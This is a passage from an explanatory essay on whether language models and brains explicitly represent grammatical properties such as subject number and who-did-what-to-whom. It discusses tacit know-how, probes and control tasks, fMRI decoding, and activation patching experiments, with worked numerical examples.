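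Some animal behaviour also looks as if it follows explicit steps when it does not. Spitzer recounts the philosopher Andy Clark's explanation of how a female cricket finds a mate by his song without recognising the song, working out where it comes from or planning a route, although the task seems to require all three. Her breathing tube transmits mainly the frequency of her own species' song, and each burst of song makes her turn and walk a short way. Because the song repeats, she corrects her course as she goes. The description "she knows where he is and is going there" predicts her behaviour well, even though she has no map or plan.

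Clark concludes that the cricket has nothing worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer disagrees, because the cricket's body evolved to carry information about how to find a mate. This is partly a dispute about a word, but Cummins describes a practical difference between explicit beliefs and tacit know-how. A novice at repairing appliances believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and infers that she should check the plug. An expert just checks the plug whenever an appliance won't start. The novice is slower and makes different mistakes, but she can also use her belief for other purposes, such as making sure a dangerous appliance stays off. Similarly, a network with an explicit state for "plural subject" could use it to choose "are" and, later in the text, "they". A network with only tacit know-how about verbs would need separate know-how for pronouns.

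### Why some know-how must be tacit

Suppose a system could follow a rule only by looking it up. To move a knight, it would find an entry describing how knights move. It would then have to recognise that the entry applied to this piece and turn the entry into a move. To do that, it would have to look up a second rule about how to apply the first, then a third about how to apply the second, and so on for ever, so it would never move the knight. Any system that does follow rules must therefore, at some point, apply one simply because its parts work that way.

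Computers end this regress in their hardware. Cummins imagines a chess program with an instruction to bring out the queen early. The program executes the instruction without representing it. Another system, called an interpreter, may read the instruction, but the chess program cannot reason about it or reconsider it. Cummins says a rubber band follows the rule "if pulled, then stretch" in the same limited sense.

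Critics have used a regress argument against Fodor's inner language too. If people need an inner language to learn and understand English, they would seem to need another language to understand the inner one. Laurence and Margolis (1997), in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*, reject this criticism. One way to avoid the regress is to suppose that the brain uses the inner language without having to understand it, as a chip executes instructions. Believers in inner sentences can therefore accept that some know-how is tacit. The argument about the knight shows only that some of a system's know-how must be tacit. It leaves open whether a language model has explicit states for thousands of grammatical properties or for very few.

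### AlphaZero, bacteria and language models

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, applies Dennett's ideas to part of what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, the assumption that everything a language model knows has its own direction. If we found an "Arabic" direction, for example, we would learn something about the format in which the model stores its conclusion. We would still need to know how the model recognises Arabic, which may involve know-how with no direction of its own.

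Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep found better results on average after A. Some state in the program must correspond to the choice of A, but there may be no state that represents why A is better, because the reason lies in the whole search. The example shows only that a system can act on good reasons that none of its states represent. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like this in the weights of a language model.

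Goals can be tacit as well. A bacterium behaves roughly as if it aimed to leave as many descendants as possible. It does so through many separate reactions to things such as food and poisons, none of which represents that aim. If a language model could pursue a goal in this way, failing to find a direction for the goal would not show that the model lacked it.

An invented network shows how finding the subject could be tacit. Each plural noun before the verb adds 1 to a total and each singular noun subtracts 1, but a noun within two words after a preposition counts for only 0.2. The network outputs "are" if the total is above zero and "is" if it is below. For "The keys to the cabinet" the total is

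1 − 0.2 = 0.8

so the network correctly outputs "are". For "Behind the cabinets the key" the total is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and it correctly outputs "is". The total usually reveals the subject's number, but no state marks which noun is the subject. The network would go wrong if a singular subject came before six plural nouns in phrases like "to the cabinets", since −1 + 6 × 0.2 = 0.2. Hardly anyone writes such sentences, so "it finds the subject and copies its number" would predict the network almost perfectly.

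Training might well produce arrangements like this. Dennett suggested that evolution produces good designs by taking activity that originally had no function and giving it modest roles in a widely distributed process. Someone who examined one of these roles in isolation might not be able to say what it was for.

However, language models demonstrably have some explicit representations. Smith accepts that researchers have found many directions for recognisable properties, including one that affects whether a model refuses a request. He also expects a chess player to have some explicit representation of the board. A general reason to expect explicit states is that when many later steps need the same information, it is efficient to compute it once and keep the result. Whether a subject is singular or plural is a plausible example, since verbs and pronouns both depend on it.

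### Two machines that usually agree

In an invented example, three machines each choose the verb form for 100 sentences that stop just before the verb. In 95 of the sentences, the subject and the noun nearest the verb are both singular or both plural, often because they are the same noun. In the other 5 they differ, as in "The keys to the cabinet". The first machine makes the verb agree with the subject, and the second makes it agree with the nearest noun. The third, the careless machine, also uses the subject but randomly picks the wrong verb form 5% of the time. The table gives the number of sentences for which the description "it tracks the subject" predicts each machine's choice.

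| Sentences | Subject machine | Nearest-noun machine | Careless machine (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 where the nouns match | 95 | 95 | 90.25 |
| 5 where the nouns differ | 5 | 0 | 4.75 |
| All 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 100 new ones where the nouns differ | 100 | 0 | 95 |

The description predicts the nearest-noun machine and the careless machine equally well on the original 100 sentences, but it is a true account of how only the careless machine works, apart from its slips. The pattern of errors distinguishes the two machines. If the careless machine made exactly five errors, the chance that they would all fall on the five sentences where the nouns differ is about 1 in 75 million.

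A researcher who tests ordinary sentences may miss the problem. If 5% of sentences have nouns that differ, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing none of them, because 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. The researcher would need 59 random sentences for a 95% chance of including at least one. Someone who suspects that the machine uses the nearest noun can write such a sentence straight away.

Good as-if descriptions rely on things that usually occur together, so they tend to fail when conditions change and those things no longer do. A description should be tested on those cases. A high score on sentences like the ones that suggested the description adds little evidence, because the nearest-noun machine would get that score too.

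Passing the test still doesn't show that any part of a machine matches the description. The network that adds up votes would get all 5 difficult sentences right if each had one noun in a phrase like "to the cabinet", and so would a large enough table of sentence openings. Difficult sentences can show which rule a machine's choices follow, but a researcher has to look inside the machine to learn whether it has an explicit state for the subject.

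### Idealisation in science

Scientists often use descriptions that they know to be incomplete or false. A road map leaves out the trees, but what it does show can be accurate. An idealised description includes something false. Astronomers can calculate the earth's orbit well by treating all its mass as if it were at its centre of gravity, but this doesn't explain the tides, which arise because the moon pulls harder on the near side of the earth than on the far side. Economists treat people as if they were perfectly rational, which may predict how a rise in price affects sales but not how a panic starts.

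The AI pioneer John McCarthy thought that concepts like belief work the same way. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he objected to demanding a definition that settles, for every possible state of the world, whether somebody has a belief. He argued that such concepts are meaningful only within approximate theories.

*Intentional Systems*, an early paper by Dennett, gives a reason to accept the approximation. People seldom predict a computer from its physical state, because there are far too many variables. A description in terms of purposes avoids this problem, but it can't predict a breakdown. Someone who knows that a chess program is trying to win can often guess its next move, but can't tell that the computer is about to overheat.

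In *The Brain Abstracted*, Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that all of neuroscience depends on simplification. Neuroscientists simplify both their experiments and their models because the brain has an enormous number of varied parts, keeps changing, and shows patterns at many scales. One of Chirimuuta's main examples is the "simple cells" of the visual cortex, which textbooks describe as responding to edges at a particular angle. More recent studies use conditions closer to natural behaviour and try to capture more of what the classic models left out. Chirimuuta says that most findings about the neural basis of cognition strictly hold only in the laboratory, but doesn't think this makes neuroscience as limited as a theory of falling that covers only objects in a vacuum and can't explain how a leaf drifts to the ground.

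Talk of representation is also a simplification on this view. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) explains that when neuroscientists say a neuron's firing represents a face, they leave out the causal chain from the face to the neuron. There may be no such chain, since it is possible to represent a face that doesn't exist. Artificial networks used as models of the brain also leave out a great deal. *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, a commentary on Chirimuuta's book, gives the example of models that treat neurons as processing information and other brain cells as mere support. Chirimuuta regards these models as partial analogies rather than literal descriptions of the brain.

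In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, Chirimuuta explains the success of simplified models by scientists' goals, such as treating diseases and building technology. A model can help with these if it isolates the causes scientists can manipulate, even if it misdescribes much else. Chirimuuta calls this position haptic realism, after the word for active touch, because it holds that we learn about an object by handling it and that our handling partly shapes what we find.

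Some philosophers think this concedes too little to realism, and Haueis (2026) summarises their replies in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*. Zoe Drayson argues that even if practical goals shape how scientists acquire knowledge, the results can still be true. Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues see a tension within haptic realism. According to this view, researchers interact with brains, which literally contain neurons, but neurons are also idealised patterns that may not represent anything in reality.

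Drayson's reply seems right for the invented machines. "It tracks the subject" simplifies all of them because it leaves out their parts. It is incomplete but true of the subject machine, and false of the nearest-noun machine. Simplifying both machines doesn't make the description equally unrealistic for both. Chirimuuta's warning about laboratory conditions still matters, as does Brette's, because testing only tidy sentences could make the two machines look the same.

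### A rival account of grammatical text

Perhaps "it finds the subject" is only an as-if description of real language models too. In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) argues that transformers produce grammatical text without processing language as people do. According to Klein, cognitive science has shown that people use structures richer than a list. In a tree, for example, "to the cabinet" branches off from "the keys". Klein doubts that transformers can build trees.

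Klein's main reason is that in most language models a token's vector receives information only from earlier tokens. Compare "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". The word "fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but a reader finds out which only from the later words. In a transformer with this restriction, the vector for "fish" is the same in both sentences at every layer, because the later words can't change it. Apart from this restriction, a transformer's basic operations ignore word order, so engineers have to add information about position to the vectors. He concludes that a transformer's vectors form a list at most.

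Klein admits that this argument is not conclusive. The vector for a later word could hold a description of the whole structure up to that point, including a corrected entry for "fish". He sees no obvious mechanism for this and thinks it would require too much of each position. But attention can bring information from every earlier word to the later one, so the restriction itself doesn't rule this out.

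Klein's own account relies on automata. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a fixed set of states, which moves from one state to another as it reads each symbol. One for verb agreement might work like this:

1. It reads "keys" and enters the state "plural verb due".
2. It reads "to" and enters the state "plural verb due, inside a phrase".
3. It reads "cabinet" and returns to "plural verb due".

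If the next word is a verb, it should be "are". The automaton has built no tree.

A transformer can imitate an automaton without going through its states one by one. For example, an automaton that switches between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1 takes 1,000 steps to read 1,000 digits. A machine that processes all the digits at once can instead count the 1s and check whether the total is even. Bingbin Liu and colleagues call such a method a shortcut, and showed in 2022 that shortcuts exist for many automata and that transformers can learn them. Their work uses a theorem from the 1960s, which shows that simple automata connected in sequence can imitate any finite automaton. Some of these simple automata discard their previous state, and others reversibly rearrange their states. Roughly speaking, attention can imitate the first kind and MLPs the second.

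On Klein's account, a language model has learned shortcuts for some automaton that could have produced its training text. The automaton need not resemble anything in a human speaker. A gigantic lookup table could also produce texts of limited length, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would have to cover about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens. If Klein is right, transformers succeed because a far smaller automaton is good enough and they can compute its states quickly.

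Klein's account implies that transformers should struggle with automata that have no shortcut, and often with texts longer than those in their training. He also expects them to have trouble reversing strings. These limits apply to computing a single token, but current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each new token can draw on the steps already written. Klein calls his account speculative, and his examples come from OpenAI's first GPT model.

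Shortcuts would not necessarily make "plural subject" a fiction. The state "plural verb due" carries the subject's number and affects the choice of verb, so a transformer that computed this state could represent it explicitly. Klein's account conflicts more directly with the claim that the model works out the structure of the whole sentence. Nested clauses might help decide between that account and that claim. In "The keys that the man that the dogs chase owns are", the verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects, so a reader who has just reached "dogs" has to remember that the three nouns are plural, singular and plural. An automaton needs a separate state for each combination, so at least 8 states for three nouns and 1,024 for ten. A model that used a small automaton would therefore start to fail as the nesting got deeper. But people quickly lose track of such sentences too, so failure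 alone would not show that a model handles grammar differently from us.

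## Evidence from reading features out of models and brains

If a language model has a state such as "plural verb due", its activations should differ between sentences with plural subjects and sentences with singular ones. Researchers usually look for the difference by training a probe, a classifier that predicts the subject's number from the activations. Neuroscientists use a similar method on brain recordings, called decoding. Both methods have found a great deal of grammatical information, including who did what to whom, but it is often hard to tell how much of it the probe or decoder learned in training.

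### How to train a probe

To build a probe for plural subjects, researchers collect a few thousand sentence openings and label each one "singular" or "plural". They run the openings through the model and save the activation vector at one token and one layer, for example at the last word before the verb. The model's weights stay as they were. Training adjusts only the probe, which for two labels usually has this form:

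probability of "plural" = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a direction and b is a constant. The measurement along the direction is w · h, calculated as before. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose training produces w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = −3. A sentence with a measurement of 5 gets σ(2) = 0.88, so the probe labels it "plural". A sentence with a measurement of 1 gets σ(−2) = 0.12 and the label "singular". Training starts from arbitrary values of w and b and adjusts them in small steps to make the correct labels more probable. If there are more than two labels, the probe has a direction and a constant for each one and picks the label with the highest score.

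A good score on the training sentences is weak evidence that the probe has found a feature. If a layer has 4,000 units, the probe has 4,000 numbers to adjust, and it can usually sort 1,000 sentences perfectly even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore test the probe on sentences they kept out of training and compare its score with that of guessing. If 70% of the test sentences have singular subjects, always guessing "singular" scores 70%.

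### Trees and subjects in BERT

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced a structural probe to look for the grammar of a whole sentence. Linguists often draw this grammar as a tree, in which a line joins each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", "keys" depends on "rust" and "cabinet" depends on "keys". So "keys" is one link from the verb, while "cabinet" is two links away even though it comes right before the verb.

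Hewitt and Manning trained a single matrix, B, for all sentences. They wanted the number of links between any two words to be close to

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

which is the squared distance between the two words' vectors after B has transformed them. Squaring lets the distances add up along the tree. If B puts "rust" at (0, 0), "keys" at (1, 0) and "cabinet" at (1, 1), the squared distance is 1 from "rust" to "keys", 1 from "keys" to "cabinet" and 2 from "rust" to "cabinet". The method recovered much of the trees from the vectors of BERT, an early transformer from Google, and far less from vectors that represented each word without its context.

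Klein's main reason for doubting that transformers build trees does not apply to BERT, because each token in BERT receives information from later words as well as earlier ones. The structural probe shows that distances between words in the syntax tree can be recovered from BERT's vectors, though BERT might not use them.

In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) tested whether grammatical subjects can be told apart from objects in the vectors of multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on text in about a hundred languages. For each of 24 languages, they took the vectors of 1,012 nouns that were subjects of verbs with an object, and of 1,012 nouns that were objects. They trained a small classifier at each of 13 layers to distinguish the two. In layers 7 to 10, accuracy was above 90% for most languages, compared with 50% for guessing. At layer 10, classifiers trained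 on one language and tested on another were right 82.61% of the time on average.

The training data did not include subjects of verbs that have no object, such as "the lawyer" in "The lawyer laughed". English treats these like other subjects, so we say "she laughed" just as we say "she chased him". Basque marks them like objects, and Hindi and Urdu partly follow the same pattern. The classifiers labelled most of these nouns as subjects, but those trained on Basque, Hindi or Urdu did so less often. The same difference appeared when the researchers tested the classifiers on other languages. The vectors for a Basque subject and object seem to reflect a rule of Basque that is not visible in either noun's own sentence.

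However, "subject" may be slightly the wrong label for what these classifiers detected. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the classifiers' decisions also depended heavily on whether the noun was animate, its case, and whether the sentence was passive. They suggest that in multilingual BERT, being a subject is a matter of degree and depends partly on meaning, as some linguists think it does in human language. A classifier that relied mainly on whether a noun was animate would also transfer well between languages, since people and animals are often the ones who do things.

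### Improbable and impossible events

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used an even simpler probe to study whether language models distinguish kinds of strange events. Someone can cool a drink with ice, which is ordinary, or with snow, which is improbable. Cooling it with fire is impossible, and cooling it with yesterday is nonsense. The researchers took pairs of sentences like these and saved the vector at each final full stop. To separate improbable events from impossible ones, they computed

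v = average of (h for the improbable sentence − h for the impossible sentence)

For each new pair of sentences, the researchers measured both along v and labelled the one with the higher value "improbable". This was right roughly 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, according to Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026).

The method only chooses a layer and takes an average, so it has little room to memorise anything. Lepori and colleagues also tested it on sentences unlike those they had built it from. The impossible events they built it from broke laws of physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, but the test included biologically impossible events, such as being born with two wings. Other pairs used identical words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The method can tell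 these apart only if the vector at the full stop contains some information about who bought what.

The directions did at least as well as the probability the model assigned to each sentence, and sometimes much better. That probability was misleading for sentences like "The scientific research was funded by the microscope", where a related word makes nonsense look likely. The directions also reflected people's uncertainty. When volunteers judged whether someone could stay awake for five days, 53% said it was possible, and an estimate from the vectors of Google's Gemma 2 9B was 67%. For five years, the figures were 5% and 25%. An estimate from sentence probabilities hardly distinguished the two, at 63% for five days and 60% for five years. These results are for models with at least 2 billion weights, and the directions were less reliable in smaller models.

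### Is the knowledge in the model or in the probe?

A probe can contribute knowledge of its own, as Goedecke's mind-reader did by knowing German. Goedecke imagines using a model the size of GPT-4 to probe a toy model that can't answer questions about what Bob thinks Anna knows. The toy model's activations record the words of the question, so the large model could work out the answer from them, making it look as if the toy model has the concept. In the extreme case, a row of zeros "contains" the prime numbers, since anyone can pick out the second, third, fifth and seventh zeros. The primes come from the rule for picking, not from the zeros. Goedecke concludes that the more sophisticated a probe is, the less we should trust it.

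Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that preserve everything about a sentence. To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, they gave it a second task with meaningless labels.

Their main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept wherever it occurred. "Keys" might always be an adverb, for example. Nothing in the language model's own training could have taught it these labels, so the probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as

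accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and tested probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

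All four probes do equally well on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units could also memorise most of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to recognise there.

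Researchers still use control tasks. Barez and colleagues include them in their 2026 survey, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to parts of speech. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best probe for the task simply memorises each word's label. A low control score therefore shows that a probe is bad at memorising words, but the probe could still add knowledge of its own in other ways.

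*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real labels and accuracy on random ones, gave the wrong answer. Its method trains a prompt instead of a classifier, so the language model does the labelling. The method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, which made it the least selective method by that measure. Another test in the same paper ranked it the most selective. Control tasks rely on the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels, which fails when the language model takes part in the learning.

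*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead evaluates a probe by how long a message would have to be to convey all the correct labels to somebody who already has the vectors. A probe that memorises thousands of words makes the message longer, so the measure includes the observer's knowledge, as the German example seemed to require.

Neither method detects a wrong label, such as "plural subject" for a probe that really detects plural first nouns. A control that targets the rival explanation can help. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control on probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will correct a wrong answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, one of the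 paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A researcher could test the "plural subject" label in the same way, by shuffling the labels among sentences that all begin with a plural noun. A probe that only detected first nouns would then have no advantage over its shuffled version.

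### Agents and patients in the brain

Brain researchers usually study the roles in an event rather than grammatical subjects and objects. The agent is whoever does something, and the patient is whoever it happens to. The dog is the agent in both "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog", but the subject of the second sentence is the cat.

Frankland and Greene (2015), in *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex*, looked for these roles with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in thousands of small cubes called voxels. Each voxel contains a very large number of neurons. In one experiment, 25 people read sentences that combined four nouns ("dog", "cat", "girl" and "man") with five verbs, including "chased" and "bumped". Each of the 60 possible events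 appeared six times, in the active or passive voice, chosen at random.

The researchers trained linear classifiers on some of the verbs to name the agent or the patient from the pattern across voxels, then tested them on the other verbs. They found two neighbouring areas on the left side of the brain, near the ear, one carrying information about the agent and the other about the patient. They compared these areas to a computer's data registers, which hold the current value of a variable.

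It matters that the areas were separate, because an area that registered only which two nouns were in the sentence would let a classifier name the agent and the patient equally well. It would get each right half the time, twice the rate of guessing among four nouns. The passives matter too, because the agent comes first in active sentences, so an area that followed word order could seem to represent the agent. *Decoding words during sentence production* shows an area following word order in recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. Activity in the area that controls speech movements followed the spoken order of the nouns, even in passives such as "Frankenstein is being hit by Dracula".

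Later work complicated the simple picture of two registers. Frankland and Greene (2019), in *A representational asymmetry for composition in the human left-middle temporal gyrus*, reanalysed the same data with a separate classifier for each verb. In another nearby area, they could identify who was chased or who was bumped, but not the chaser or the bumper, better than chance. This fits the view of some linguists that a verb combines first with its object and then with its subject. A second experiment, with new sentences such as "the moose chased the cow", also fitted this view, but a direct comparison with the opposite order was not statistically significant. In another fMRI study, *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production*, information about roles was spread across a large network in the left hemisphere.

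### Do models and brains represent roles alike?

Linear classifiers can find information in brain activity about who does what to whom in a sentence. Language models contain similar information, but may organise it differently. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, James Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) tested this with sentences that share words but differ in meaning. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a powerful fMRI scanner, most of them seeing each sentence four times. The sentences came in six groups of 18. In the group based on "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", some variants added details or changed a word, and others swapped the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

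The researchers did not train a probe. For every pair of sentences, they calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were, and how similar a computer model's representations of the same two sentences were. They then correlated the two lists of similarities. A model scores well if it treats as similar the sentences that produce similar brain activity. Across all 5,778 pairs, every kind of model had a positive correlation, since most pairs differ in their words and all the models register that. The 918 pairs from within the same group were much harder:

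| Model | Correlation with the brain's language areas |
|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 |
| Separate vector for each role | 0.070 |

The correlations are negative because swapping roles barely changes the words, so the models represent the two sentences as similar, while the brain patterns differ more. Before the study, Fodor and colleagues publicly predicted that the role-based model would do best, followed by the transformers and then the word average.

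This doesn't show that transformers lack information about roles, as the researchers emphasise. When they asked GPT-4 how similar in meaning the sentences in each pair were, its ratings for the hard pairs had a correlation of 0.838 with those of about 500 people. They also used GPT-4 to label the roles for the model that matched the brain best. An invented example shows how information can be present but barely affect similarity. Suppose a sentence's vector has one number for its words and one for who did what, and two sentences with swapped roles are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The standard measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, is

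(3 × 3 + 1 × (−1)) / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8

so they count as very similar. A probe that reads only the second number would tell them apart every time.

The brain data also call for caution. A correlation of 0.070 is small, even for noisy recordings. On the hard pairs, people's own similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain activity, which is odd if that activity reflects what the sentences mean, though the researchers point out that the raters were different people doing a different task. The transformers in the main comparison were mostly older models built to produce a single vector per sentence, which may lose distinctions that the vectors for individual words preserve. The study is good evidence that these sentence vectors reflect roles less strongly than brain activity does, but weaker evidence of how a current model processes a sentence.

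### Present, usable and used

Neuroscientists often treat successful decoding as strong evidence of what a brain area represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this assumption the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. Their best example is the decoding of motion from visual cortex. Most neurons in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, and other evidence shows that the area specialises in motion. In the primary visual cortex, V1, fewer than half of the neurons are sensitive to motion. Yet in one fMRI study, a classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. The classifier probably used a slight bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which is detectable in fMRI voxels but has little to do with how the brain represents motion.

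A failure to decode can also mislead. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that certain areas strongly represent the identity of a face, but researchers could not decode identity from fMRI data from the same areas.

Defenders of decoding reply that a linear classifier combines many inputs, much as a neuron does, so other neurons should be able to read any information that the classifier can read in one step. Everyone in this debate agrees that it is not enough for the information to be present. The cells of the retina already contain all the information that vision uses, but much of it is in a form that other neurons could not easily use to guide action. Ritchie and colleagues answer that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" because they exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

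Ritchie and colleagues are not satisfied by a link to behaviour either. In one experiment, people judged shapes, and researchers could decode the category of the shape from two parts of the visual system. In only one of the two parts, decoding worked when people answered correctly but failed when they made mistakes. This suggests that only that part guided their answers. But an area's activity can correlate with the information that guides behaviour without guiding behaviour itself. Ritchie and colleagues would put more trust in a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the arrangement of the brain patterns. For example, people should categorise an object faster if its pattern lies far from the boundary between two categories, and in two experiments they did.

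Part of this criticism is weaker for language models. Voxel values are averages that a scanner produces, and no neuron receives them, so a classifier that uses them may be reading something that no part of the brain could. In a transformer, the probe works on the same vector that the next layer receives, and a single unit there could compute w · h. A successful linear probe therefore shows that the information is present and in a usable form, which is more than a probe with a large hidden layer can show.

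Classifiers can distinguish subjects from objects using multilingual BERT's vectors, but that isn't evidence that BERT uses the difference to predict words. To find out, researchers have to remove the difference and see whether BERT's predictions change.

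## Evidence from changing internal activity

A probe may detect activity that records what a network is doing without affecting it, just as changing the numbers on a scoreboard does not change how anybody plays. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this comparison to explain an experiment on the company's model Claude. Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered "soccer", they could read "soccer" from its activations. To test whether this activity only recorded a choice made elsewhere in the model, they removed the "soccer" pattern and added an equally strong "rugby" pattern. Claude then answered "rugby", which would not have happened if the pattern had only recorded the choice.

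An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a probe because it separates states that normally occur together. In ordinary sentences, a state that rises with plural subjects rises along with many others, any of which might determine the verb. If a researcher changes only that state in the layer, any change in the verb must come from the edit.

### Replacing an activation in "The keys to the cabinet"

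One common intervention is activation replacement, or activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save the vector for every token at every layer. The model gives each possible next token a score, and "are" scores 3 points more than "is".
2. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet". Now "are" scores 2 points less than "is".
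3. Run the singular opening again, but at one token and one layer, put in the saved vector from the plural opening. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Compare the scores. If "are" now leads by 2, the difference has moved from −2 to 2. A complete change would have moved it from −2 to 3, so the replacement has had 4/5, or 80%, of the full effect.
5. Repeat this for other tokens and layers.

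Replacing the vector for "key" before the first layer must have the full effect, because it amounts to changing the word. Replacing the vector for "cabinet" after the last layer must also have the full effect, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. Replacements at the layers in between are more informative, because they show roughly where attention moves the information from "key" to "cabinet".

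Replacing a whole vector also copies everything else that differs between the two runs. To test one direction, a researcher changes only the measurement along it. Suppose the vector is (3, 4, 1) for the plural opening and (1, 0.5, 2) for the singular one. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), these measure 5 and 1. Adding 4 times the direction to the singular vector gives

(1, 0.5, 2) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.4, 3.7, 2)

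which measures 5, like the plural vector, while the third activation stays at 2.

If the verb changes, the researcher should check that an equally large push in a random direction does not have the same effect. The researcher can also test the label by copying the measurement from "Behind the cabinets the key" into "Behind the cabinet the key". The model should switch to "are" if the direction carries the number of the first noun, but stay with "is" if it carries the number of the subject, which is singular in both sentences.

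### Editing grammatical number, and a bridge

In 2023, Sophie Hao and Tal Linzen edited grammatical number in BERT, a model that predicts missing words and so can fill in a hidden verb. They found directions in its activations that encoded whether the subject was singular or plural, and changing the activations along these directions changed BERT's verb forms as they had predicted. The information was at the subject's position in the first layer and at the verb's position in the last. In the middle layers it was spread over several positions, especially when a sentence contained more than one clue to the subject's number. BERT therefore uses at least some of the grammatical information that probes find in it.

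A better-known edit used a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers at Anthropic, who reported the edit in May 2024, found the direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a few active directions. When they held the value along this direction at ten times its usual maximum, the model kept bringing up the bridge and described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form. Anthropic let the public talk to a version called Golden Gate Claude for about a day.

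The direction is almost certainly related to the bridge, given the effect of the edit. But the edit set its value far higher than any that occurs in normal use, so we learn what the direction can make the model do, but much less about what it contributes when Claude answers an ordinary question about San Francisco. Copying a value from another sentence, as in the example of the keys, largely avoids this problem.

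### A formula for words in roles

Who did what to whom is harder to edit, because it depends on how the words fit together. Suppose a network represents "cats" as the vector (1, 2) and "dogs" as (3, 1). If it represented a sentence by adding its words' vectors, "Cats chase dogs" and "Dogs chase cats" would both be (4, 3) plus the vector for "chase".

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in which each role also has a vector. To combine a word with a role, multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's. If "subject" is (1, 1) and "object" is (1, −1), then, leaving out the verb:

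- "Cats chase dogs" is (1, 1, 2, 2) + (3, −3, 1, −1) = (4, −2, 3, 1)
- "Dogs chase cats" is (3, 3, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 2, −2) = (4, 2, 3, −1)

The two sentences now differ, and the subject is easy to recover. Averaging the first two numbers, and separately the last two, gives (1, 2), or "cats", for the first sentence and (3, 1), or "dogs", for the second. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) explains the general version of this step, called unbinding.

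McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at this arrangement by themselves. The team, which includes Linzen and Smolensky, used the formula

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is the vector for a word, each r is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication in the example. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the network's activations. The researchers choose which roles to try, and training adjusts f, r, W and b to bring the formula's output as close as possible to those activations. The researchers then replace the activations with the formula's output and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

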